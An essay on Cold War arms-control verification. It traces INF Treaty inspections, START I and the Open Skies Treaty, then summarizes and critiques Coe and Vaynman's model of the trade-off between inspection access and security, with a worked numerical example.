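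A reporter asked what would happen if the Soviets demanded to see CIA headquarters. An official said that the Americans would then demand to see KGB headquarters, and that Moscow would probably show restraint because it had more to lose from such an exchange. Few American officials expected the Soviet Union to accept the whole plan anyway.

### Second thoughts in Washington

Within four days of the offer, officials were discussing what would happen if Moscow accepted. *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quotes Shultz as saying that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter." Senator Pete Wilson of California, which had many of the plants in question, expected "a hellish problem" but thought the country could solve it. Gorbachev had reportedly told American visitors that he might be more demanding than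 they were.

He soon gave them reason to believe it. In April he offered Shultz a verification system that went further than the United States was ready to go. In July he agreed to give up all INF missiles worldwide instead of keeping some in Asia. In August Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, proposed very strict inspection of missile sites and factories.

Resistance now came from the American side. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed the plan because they feared that the Soviets might agree to it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, said that nobody had thought seriously about how Soviet inspectors would affect America if they used the same rights there. A Pentagon official said that the idea of them "tramping through a Martin-Marietta missile facility drove our people up the wall." William Colby had earlier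 remarked on Soviet colonels at Lockheed, but nobody had needed to act on that remark while there was no prospect of Soviet inspections.

Over a weekend in late August, Reagan approved a much smaller plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the United States withdrew its demand for continuous inspection of the Soviet plants that made, assembled and maintained missiles, and sharply limited visits to suspected sites. Gennadi Gerasimov, the Soviet spokesman, praised the change.

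American conservatives were furious. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation said that the new arrangements did not rule out Soviet cheating, and Senator Orrin Hatch predicted an outcry. The White House answered that the tougher measures had become unnecessary because a complete ban would leave no legal factories or launch sites to inspect.

This defence was partly right. The March proposal would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles and, as Perry had noted of mobile missiles, a numerical limit is harder to check than a complete ban. But a complete ban does not make hidden missiles easier to find, and Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, admitted as much in a speech a week after the treaty was signed. In the speech, which is in a file released as CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that only inspections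 at any time and place, with no refusals, offered any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had not hidden a missile. The administration had decided that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in American interests.

Some hard-liners had supported the March plan because they expected it to make Moscow refuse a treaty. Others sincerely wanted the inspections. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States, as the more open society, had more to learn from them. Perle may have been right about the total amount of information each side would gain, but Soviet inspectors would have gone to places that the United States kept closed, as the CIA had feared in 1951. These included plants working on stealth aircraft, radar and new manufacturing methods.

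This episode also weakens the old American claim that a country with nothing to hide should welcome inspectors. The United States had no plan to conceal INF missiles in the Martin Marietta plant, but it refused inspection to protect other secrets there, which was much the same reason Soviet diplomats had been giving since the 1940s.

### What the two sides agreed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles in the agreed range within three years. The National Security Archive describes its verification arrangements as based on the American proposal of March 1987. The treaty did follow that proposal's general approach, but it dropped the inspectors' right to go anywhere and limited them to places on an agreed list.

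Each country declared the number, locations and technical characteristics of its missiles and launchers. Inspectors then checked these declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. They could also make short-notice visits to declared sites during the three years of reductions and for ten years afterwards (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty allowed each side 20 of these visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end.

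A Soviet officer described the inspection procedure in an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry without saying where they wanted to go. They had up to 24 hours to name the site, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there. The inspection could last another 24 hours. The hosts could have driven an SS-20 into a forest in nine hours, so the treaty barred them from moving missiles out of the site soon after the inspectors named it.

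In a message to the Senate, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, Reagan said that the short-notice inspections were designed to help verify Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces not covered by the treaty, along with sensitive intelligence and defence sites. This protection came mainly from limiting inspections to a list of declared sites, so an American company that had never handled INF missiles did not have to expect Soviet inspectors.

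### The plant at Votkinsk

The treaty also let each side continuously monitor one of the other's plants. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had produced the Pershing II. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the SS-20 had been assembled. Up to 30 foreign inspectors could live at each site.

Votkinsk was a difficult case because the plant was still making the SS-25, the long-range missile that the two governments had argued about under SALT II. The SS-25 was legal under the INF Treaty, but it was only slightly larger than the SS-20 and, like it, travelled on a truck in a sealed canister. The Americans had to make sure that nobody was smuggling an SS-20 out of the plant in an SS-25 canister (The Moscow Times, 2012). They could have opened every canister, but that would have revealed the details of a missile the Soviet Union was entitled to keep secret.

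The Americans instead installed a large X-ray machine at the gate. It scanned part of the missile through the canister wall, so inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without seeing how the permitted missile worked. This is one of the clearest Cold War cases of engineers easing the trade-off between transparency and security. But it worked only because the two missiles differed in size, and such an X-ray could not have distinguished a missile with permitted software from one with forbidden software.

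It also led to a quarrel in March 1990, when the Soviet Union sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the machine. They settled the matter soon afterwards.

The monitoring could not stop Moscow from threatening Europe with other missiles. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* that the Soviets could aim their new SS-25s at the European targets the SS-20s had covered.

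### Missiles and inspections

The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, or 1,846 in total. The United States destroyed 677 intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range missiles, or 846 in total. The Soviet total included 239 new SS-23 missiles, which Moscow said could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty's range. Gorbachev gave them up anyway, and his military criticised him heavily for it.

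In August 1988, 17 months after Washington had complained that it had never seen an SS-20, General Roland Lajoie took a team to the test range at Kapustin Yar to watch the first one destroyed. Lajoie reports in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access to the missiles in their canisters and measured them first to confirm what they were. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 declared SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993).

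The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the inspections. According to a later summary from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States conducted 452 inspections, not counting its permanent presence at Votkinsk. American staff also escorted 270 foreign teams around sites in the United States and Western Europe. The two sides had the same rights, but the United States conducted more inspections mainly because the Soviet Union had more missiles.

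These figures do not show that the Soviet declaration was complete. In February 1988 the *New York City Tribune* reported that Leonard Perroots, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the Soviets had more SS-20s than they had declared. According to the newspaper's sources, Carlucci, by then defense secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked Perroots to lower his estimate. If the story was accurate, it is another example of officials wanting intelligence to suit their policy.

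Nitze answered such doubts by arguing that a few hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing. No hidden Soviet force of SS-20s has been found since. But in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which Moscow had supplied to three of its allies without telling the American negotiators. The Soviet government said it had handed them over before signing the treaty and no longer owned them. Inspectors could not have found these missiles, because the bases were not on the list of sites they could inspect.

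Inspection also had a political purpose. Thomas Halsted, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that many Americans now equated verification with inspection, and that the inspectors were a major reason the public supported the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Years later the United States accused Russia of developing a new cruise missile with a forbidden range. By then neither side had the right to send inspectors to the other. The United States withdrew from the treaty, which ended in August 2019.

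### START I

The treaty on long-range weapons took longer than Gorbachev had hoped and was harder to verify, because it limited missiles and warheads rather than banning them. In December 1987 the Soviets agreed that it should include every type of inspection in the INF Treaty, more monitoring of factories and, in principle, visits to suspect sites.

Moscow then asked for more inspection than Washington wanted to allow. In a letter to *The Washington Post* in April 1989, Colonel General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff called for comprehensive verification of strategic weapons, including their manufacture and movement. He was even willing to let inspectors search any train for hidden missile launchers. CIA director William Webster told reporters that going so far could be "difficult if not dangerous" for the United States (Ottaway, 1989, *CIA Warns of Arms Verification Scheme*).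 He said that the Soviet Union had a "whole wasteland" in which to hide weapons, while American territory was easier to inspect. He considered unrestricted access to the most sensitive American sites a very large concession to make for confidence that the Soviets were not cheating.

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I in July 1991. It adopted the INF system of declarations, short-notice visits and permanent monitoring, including the inspectors at Votkinsk. Inspectors could now look under the nose cones of selected missiles to count the warheads. Perry had thought in 1977 that Americans would never allow this. With a few exceptions, the treaty also banned the encoding of test signals and required each side to give the other its recordings, so they no longer had to argue about which signals mattered. START I expired in 2009.

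### Bush revives Open Skies

In May 1989 Bush proposed an exchange of observation flights, an idea Moscow had turned down when Eisenhower proposed it 34 years earlier. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block 1999), a history published by the US Defense Department, describes the offer as partly a political manoeuvre. Gorbachev's proposals were attracting more attention than Bush's, and the administration also wanted to test whether his talk of openness was genuine. Bush first considered a treaty between the two superpowers, but on the Canadian government's advice he opened it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

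By 1989 both superpowers had excellent satellites, but Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, argued that aircraft could fly beneath clouds and were less predictable than a satellite in a fixed orbit. He also pointed out that smaller countries could do nothing about being photographed from space by the superpowers. An Open Skies treaty would let them take their own photographs from aircraft.

Talks began in Ottawa in February 1990. The Soviet delegates wanted simple cameras and all pictures shared among the members, because they feared that the West would otherwise use its better technology to collect intelligence. The Americans objected to sharing. Their negotiator said that countries would improve their camouflage if they could see how they looked from the air. At the next round, in Budapest, the Soviets wanted to limit camera resolution to 30 centimetres, while NATO insisted on a sharper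 15.

The talks then stopped for a year and a half, largely because of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. When they resumed in Vienna in November 1991, the Soviet delegates agreed to open all Soviet territory. The Soviet Union collapsed the next month, and Russia took its seat. The participating countries signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

### How the flights worked

The treaty gave each member a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make over others. Larger countries had larger quotas. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. A state could not fly over another more often than it let the other fly over it.

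A country planning a flight gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and submitted its route at least 24 hours before take-off. The hosts inspected the aircraft and its cameras and put their own people on board. They could insist on providing the aircraft themselves. They could ask for route changes for safety reasons but could not close an area for national security. A Russian aircraft could photograph the White House, and in August 2017 one flew over the centre of Washington.

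The final limits on the sensors were close to what Moscow had wanted. Ordinary and video cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck and recognise a type of aircraft, but not always the exact model. The equipment also had to be commercially available to every member, which prevented technically advanced countries from using their best cameras and let the hosts check that nobody was cheating.

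The Soviet side also largely got its way on sharing the photographs. The observed country received a copy, and any other member could buy one. An American negotiator in 1955 would have had little interest in these terms, because Eisenhower wanted each side to take its photographs home to study. By 1992 the main purpose was to reassure Europe, and photographs that every member could examine served that purpose better.

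The US Senate approved the treaty in 1993 without a dissenting vote. Russia did not ratify it until 2001, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002.

### Who gained from the pictures

By the end of 2018 members had made 1,426 flights, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States and its allies had flown over Russia more than 500 times, and the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States. By this count, the United States appears to have gained more from the treaty than it gave up.

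But the flights were less useful to a country that already had good satellites. American satellites generally took better pictures than the treaty allowed aircraft to take, so much of what an American crew photographed in Russia would have been familiar. The flights still had some practical advantages. A government could often predict a satellite's pass three or four days ahead and move equipment out of sight, but it learned an aircraft's route only about 24 hours in advance. Washington could also show the photographs to other governments without revealing what its satellites could do. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights to photograph Russian and Ukrainian territory and shared the results in Europe.

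The European members without satellites probably gained most. They would otherwise have had to rely on pictures the United States chose, which was uncomfortable after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

Russia had fewer good satellites than the United States, so an extra flight over America may have been worth more to Moscow than a flight over Russia was to Washington, the opposite of the situation in 1955. Some American officials complained about this imbalance, and in 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Russia might gain an unfair advantage by processing images from its new digital cameras. The danger was easy to exaggerate because, as Stowe-Thurston (2016) pointed out in *Maintaining the Treaty on Open Skies*, the digital cameras had the same 30-centimetre resolution limit, and private companies were already selling 25-centimetre satellite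 images.

### Restricted flights and the end of American and Russian membership

Most of the disputes concerned places where a government did not want aircraft. Russia refused flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty barred flights that close to the border of a non-member country, and Russia claimed that the two regions were independent countries. Nearly every other government considered them part of Georgia, which was a member. This dispute kept members from agreeing on a regular programme of flights for 2018.

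Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said that a Polish aircraft had zigzagged across the area in 2014 and disrupted civilian air traffic. Even if this was true, the treaty did not allow such a limit. The United States judged Russia to be in violation and responded by restricting Russian flights over the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and the missile defence base at Fort Greely, Alaska. Turkey also blocked a sensitive route in 2016, when it kept a Russian aircraft away from its border with Syria.

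Most of Russia remained open despite these restrictions. American support was also weakening for other reasons. The two American aircraft dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 they failed to complete about a third of their scheduled missions over Russia. Some in Congress did not want to pay for new ones while Russia was breaking the rules.

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and said that Moscow appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets for precision weapons in the United States and Europe. The Soviet Union had made much the same accusation against the American plan for aerial inspection in 1957.

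Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass their pictures of Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. The other 32 members kept the treaty, but its flights no longer covered the United States or Russia, the two countries for which Eisenhower had proposed them.

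## A bargaining model of monitoring, tested on Cold War cases

Moscow and Washington both refused inspections at times because the inspectors would have learned too much beyond what they were there to verify. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman modeled this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, published online in December 2019 and in print in 2020.

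Coe and Vaynman start from the fact that arming is wasteful. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. Two rivals that can roughly foresee the outcome of an arms race could agree to that outcome in advance and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman thought this was incomplete, because a state that is not arming can prove it by letting its rival inspect, and they wanted to know why states so rarely do.

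### Two states, one of which may arm in secret

In the model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. In each period A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it also decides whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt may fail and need repeating, but once one succeeds, everybody knows and B can demand a larger share. "Conflict" means any costly response by A, including war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.

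The table simplifies Coe and Vaynman's notation. The values in the last column are for an example further on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | value of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| T | total value of what is in dispute over all periods, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| λ | chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | chance per period that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | varies |
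| N | what B gets from conflict once newly armed | 8 |
| a, b | what A and B get if a deal breaks down | 5 and 3.5 before any access |
| c | what a closed B gets if there is no deal | 3.5 |
| S | what a deal saves, T − a − b | 1.5 |

If there is no deal, B tries to arm, as A expects, and keeps monitors out. Coe and Vaynman show that B excludes monitors only because they might learn things that would help A in a conflict. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding something illegal.

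### A deal without inspectors

In a "closed" deal, A relies on its own satellites, spies and newspaper readers. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − b) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds multiplied by B's gain, discounted because it comes later, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks losing. The deal saves S, and A can give B up to all of S as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because A then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The expression in square brackets is the combined chance of these two outcomes.

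A closed deal therefore works when A can see well enough on its own, or when B has little to gain from cheating. Warships are easier to limit this way than cyber weapons, because they are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few illegal bombs matter more when the other side has none. Perry had thought a complete ban on mobile missiles would be easier to check than a limit. Both can be right, because a ban makes cheating easier to recognise but also more rewarding.

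The model allows for missed violations but not false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder because a state might be punished even if it complied. This omission matters for the nuclear test ban talks because most of the suspicious tremors were presumably earthquakes.

### A deal with inspectors

In an "open" deal, B admits inspectors, allows flights or hands over information, which raises τ. Such a deal must meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is the same inequality as before, with the higher τ. The values of a and b may also change, because A may now do better in a conflict and B worse.

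The security requirement is

a + λN + (1 − λ)c − k/δ ≤ T

Here a is the most A can get by breaking the deal, for example by attacking while its information from the inspections is fresh. The other terms on the left add up to what B can expect if it openly expels the inspectors and starts to arm. If what each side could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than T, no division of T can satisfy both. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access, and the security requirement sets a maximum.

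If access gave A no advantage in a conflict, there would be no maximum on the monitoring B would accept, and some deal would always be possible, even if B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A could respond at least as well as it could without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race. So in the model, fear of secret cheating can cause an arms race only when A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn.

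In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect. A deal is possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, but not if it is too severe for either. An open society may therefore be willing to admit inspectors and still get no agreement, because the trade-off is too severe for its rival.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. The stakes in each period are worth 1, and both states value the next period at nine tenths of the present one, so the stakes over all periods are worth 10. B gives up 0.1 each time it tries to arm, and each attempt has one chance in five of succeeding. In a conflict, A would get 5 and B would get 3.5, but a newly armed B would get 8.

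Without a deal, A chooses conflict, which gives it 5, over leaving B alone, which would give it about 4.86. If A left B alone, B could expect about 4.79 from trying to arm, and the attempts would reduce the total from 10 to 9.64. Conflict leaves the two states with 8.5 between them, so a deal would save 1.5.

B's temptation to cheat on a closed deal is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3.5) − 0.1, or 0.71. By cheating, it risks losing 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1.5, where τ is the chance that A detects the cheating. The two are equal when τ is about 0.41. If A has only a 0.2 chance of detecting cheating through its own intelligence, B risks losing 0.49 and will cheat. If inspectors raise that chance to 0.6, B risks losing 0.92 and will comply, provided the inspectors learn nothing else that is useful to A.

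Now suppose that access, as it raises the chance of detection, moves some of the value of a conflict from B to A. Let s be the amount moved per unit increase in that chance. If s = 1, raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 moves 0.4, so A would get 5.4 from a conflict and B would get 3.1.

B could expect about 4.29 from expelling the inspectors and arming. That leaves at most 5.71 for A, so access must not improve A's position in a conflict by more than 0.71. With s = 1, the detection chance can rise to 0.91 before A's gain exceeds that limit, but with s = 4 it can rise only to 0.38.

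A higher s also makes compliance harder to prove. A could get more from a conflict, so the deal must give A a larger share, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating.

| Conflict value moved per unit of detection (s) | Detection chance needed for proof | Highest chance that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | no limit | yes |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.91 | yes |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.38 | no |

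With s = 1 and a detection chance of 0.6, both sides would do better than in a conflict if a deal gave A between 5.4 and about 5.6 and B the rest. The range of workable deals shrinks as s rises and disappears at about 2.18.

With s = 4, A insists on a detection chance of at least 0.82 and B refuses anything above 0.38. Both are being honest, and no number of visits would satisfy them both, even after years of negotiation. The dispute over whether to allow three or seven test ban inspections may have sounded similar, but s was probably low there because the visits would have revealed so little.

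### Why a free press and civilian sites help

The size of s depends on what else inspectors can see and how much of it is new to them. Coe and Vaynman compare two states. In one, a free press reports on military and economic affairs, and civilian firms with no security role own the sites that need inspecting. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army owns the sites and helps keep the government in power.

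Inspectors in an open state mostly confirm what its rival has already read, and few military secrets are near what they check. In a closed state, almost everything inspectors see is new to the rival. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in 1964 that the published Soviet military budget consisted of "sixteen words and one sum". A single visit to a Soviet base could have revealed much more. Inspectors might also have noticed corruption or discontent in the army, which a closed government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners.

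A free press also raises the chance that a rival will detect cheating without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect military rivals to reach arms agreements more often when both are open societies, though they left this for others to test.

The weapon and the terms of the deal matter too. A ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs involves a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on making those materials into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

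But s can vary within a country. In 1987 the United States, though an open society, wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its weapons plants, including privately owned ones.

### How Coe and Vaynman classify their cases

Coe and Vaynman looked at three settings: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. For each negotiation, they asked whether the states could monitor compliance on their own and, if not, how dangerous the states thought inspection would be.

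| Negotiation | Could states check without access? | Trade-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | yes | did not arise | deal without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces, same period | no | severe | no deal |
| Missile and bomber freeze, 1964 | no | severe | no deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | yes | did not arise | deal without inspectors |
| INF, first round, 1980–83 | no | severe | no deal |
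| INF, second round, 1985–87 | no | mild | deal with inspectors |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1990–2003 | no | severe | no deal |

The interwar cases are persuasive because the same governments were discussing different weapons at the same time. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Nobody could be as sure of detecting new bombers, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making them. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain feared they would discover its shortage of war supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

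In Iraq, inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question members of the security organisation that had hidden his weapons programmes. That organisation also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already placed agents on inspection teams. When Saddam obstructed the inspections, American officials took it as a sign of guilt. After the 2003 invasion, it turned out that Iraq had no such weapons.

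According to the article's abstract, the arms races in these three settings account for "almost 40%" of all arming in the past two centuries, measured by the world's inflation-adjusted military spending. This does not mean that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of all arming, or that agreements would have saved all that money. Coe and Vaynman argue more modestly that, since a severe trade-off sometimes arose in all three settings, it is probably common enough to explain a substantial share of failures to limit arms. The 40 per cent also comes largely from the Cold War, which weighs heavily in any measure based on spending.

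### The 1964 freeze proposal

The hardest case for the model is the freeze that President Lyndon Johnson proposed on 21 January 1964. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. He hoped that future generations would remember 1964 as the year the world turned away from war (Johnson 1964, *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*).

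Washington had not yet decided how to check such a freeze. In June, senior officials still disagreed about controls on launchers, limits on research and testing, which missile defences to include and whether spot inspections needed support from the air, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*. They agreed to leave guidance systems and re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, off the list of missile parts to control. Coe and Vaynman quote a warning in an American document from that year that inspections of re-entry vehicles might disclose sensitive information about American warheads. This is good evidence that the trade-off worried the United States as well as the Soviet Union.

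By the end of July, a British minister had told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) gave the Soviet reasons in a confidential history of its work under Johnson. Soviet delegates objected that the plan involved too much inspection, left out shorter-range missiles and would allow NATO's planned multilateral force, a nuclear fleet under joint allied control. Semyon Tsarapkin, now the Soviet delegate at Geneva, hinted in private that something might be possible without inspectors, but he made no counterproposal. The agency concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority.

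Another explanation for the freeze's failure, apart from the trade-off, is that the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up in numbers. Coe and Vaynman mention the Soviet disadvantage in a footnote but attribute the later success of SALT I to satellites.

Their chronology is also wrong. They date SALT I to 1979, but it was signed in 1972, eight years after the freeze proposal. They also say that the United States put spy satellites into orbit in the fifteen years after the proposal, but American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. The satellites improved after 1964, but some officials already considered them good enough. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described American intelligence on these weapons as excellent and was more willing to rely on it than the CIA or the Defense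 Department. After Khrushchev fell in October 1964, the agency drafted an offer to stop building new land-based missile and missile defence sites for two years, with each side checking the other by its own means. In the model's terms this was a closed deal, but the government did not approve it.

Washington argued over verification for years. In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) still insisted that any agreement needed verification "other than by complete reliance on unilateral intelligence". By 1967–68 the American position was to limit launchers instead of missiles and to place "maximum reliance" on national means, according to a document from the National Security Archive. Better photographs probably helped bring about this change, as did the decision to limit launchers, which photographs could show. But these changes made a treaty acceptable only to Washington. Moscow probably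 cared more that a freeze would no longer leave it inferior to the United States.

The model can account for this. A state that is far behind has more to gain from arming, so it is more tempted to cheat, and A needs a higher chance of detecting the cheating. But if so, the change between 1964 and 1972 came partly from Soviet missile production, and the case no longer isolates the effect of satellites.

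### Domestic politics

Other scholars look for the main obstacle inside governments. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, asked why states had agreed on verification for some accords but not for others. In a later book on the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, Gallagher found that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy had shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. Miller, in *Politics over Promise*, also examined domestic impediments to arms control. Krass, in the 1985 SIPRI study, thought on-site inspection was considerably less useful than many people in the West believed. If he was right, even generous access would raise the chance of detection less than the model assumes.

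Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic disputes matter so much only because the trade-off between access and security is severe. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much harm it would do. If access posed no security risk, a government could ask for as much as its most suspicious senator wanted.

This is a good answer to people who honestly doubt that the other side will comply, but it does not apply to people who want the weapon, such as the Joint Chiefs during the test ban talks. Nixon's order to demand inspectors if Moscow proposed a ban on multiple warheads is even harder to reconcile with the argument. In such a case, the official record shows a dispute over inspection even though inspection is not the real obstacle. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union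 would refuse.

Domestic politics also helps explain the INF Treaty. In August 1986 the Soviet leadership discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Oleg Grinevsky, an adviser to Gorbachev, argued that the Soviet Union would learn useful things about American troops in return. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman treat this decision as a sign that Soviet leaders now thought the trade-off was mild. But inspectors would have seen the same disorganised divisions as before. The decision went the other way because the political leaders' opinions now counted for more than the military's. Inspections may also have appealed to Gorbachev because they would help him supervise his own military and arms industry.

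Still, domestic politics cannot explain the refusal so easily in some cases. In 1984 American officials were drafting a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies, which often disagreed, all opposed giving the Soviet Union access to sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons just because it had complained. They said the United States should not make proposals it could not accept itself.

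### The pursuit of advantage

John Maurer emphasises that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. James Cameron argues that beliefs about nuclear superiority influenced how willing Washington was to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer a deal that preserves its lead to a more expensive arms race that does the same.

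The weak point in this reply is that the other side has to agree. In the model, A can always compensate B with a larger share of whatever they are disputing. The freeze would have preserved the American lead cheaply, but Johnson offered Khrushchev nothing in Berlin or elsewhere that might have made permanent inferiority acceptable. If governments cannot or will not make such concessions, a deal can fail even when it would save both sides money and inspectors would pose no danger.

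American military records show how much the nuclear lead mattered. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained of continuing pressure to negotiate cuts in nuclear forces alone, which they said would seriously reduce "the major military advantage we now enjoy". Another American paper, published by the U.S. State Department, called for keeping a strategic nuclear advantage until the Soviet bloc had significantly reduced its conventional forces, among other conditions. In their 1967 memorandum the Joint Chiefs insisted that planned improvements to American missiles go ahead under any freeze, and opposed even raising the subject of multiple warheads with Moscow.

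In the Soviet proposals of 1962–64, Gromyko suggested that each side keep a small number of missiles, perhaps fewer than a hundred, while it disarmed. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union was willing to let inspectors see these missiles at their launch sites, a partial departure from its opposition to inspecting weapons that a state kept. The United States refused because the plan would have ended its nuclear superiority and closed its foreign bases at the start, and it objected that inspectors would have no way to look for hidden missiles. So Moscow accepted some inspection of missile sites when the two forces would be roughly equal, and rejected inspection under a freeze that would have left it behind. This fits the pursuit of advantage very well, but it also fits the trade-off, because the location of a launch site is less useful to an enemy that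 has fewer than a hundred missiles.

In one exchange that year, inspection seems to have carried little danger for either side. Johnson had suggested that the United States might let inspectors see nuclear plants it was closing. In March 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, remarked that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A visit to a closed plant would have revealed little about the rest of either arsenal. But when the Soviet Union rejected a wider halt in the production of bomb material, it said the checks might reveal the size of its stockpile and endanger its security. This is the kind of fear the model describes, because the Soviet stockpile was much smaller than the American one.

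### What a few cases can establish

Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings for their differences in period, weapons and type of state. They included successes as well as failures, which is better than looking only at refused inspections. But they did not choose their cases at random, and four of the seven negotiations in the table come from one rivalry. They acknowledge that the Cold War had too many possible bargains to examine them all.

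The two Cold War pairs are also weak tests of the model. Between the freeze and SALT I, satellites improved, the Soviet missile force grew many times over, and negotiators moved from missiles to launchers. Between the two INF rounds, the Soviet Union got a new leader, engineers began designing ways to check missiles without exposing their secrets, and the terms changed from a limit to a complete ban. Any of these changes might have produced a deal, and two pairs are too few to separate their effects.

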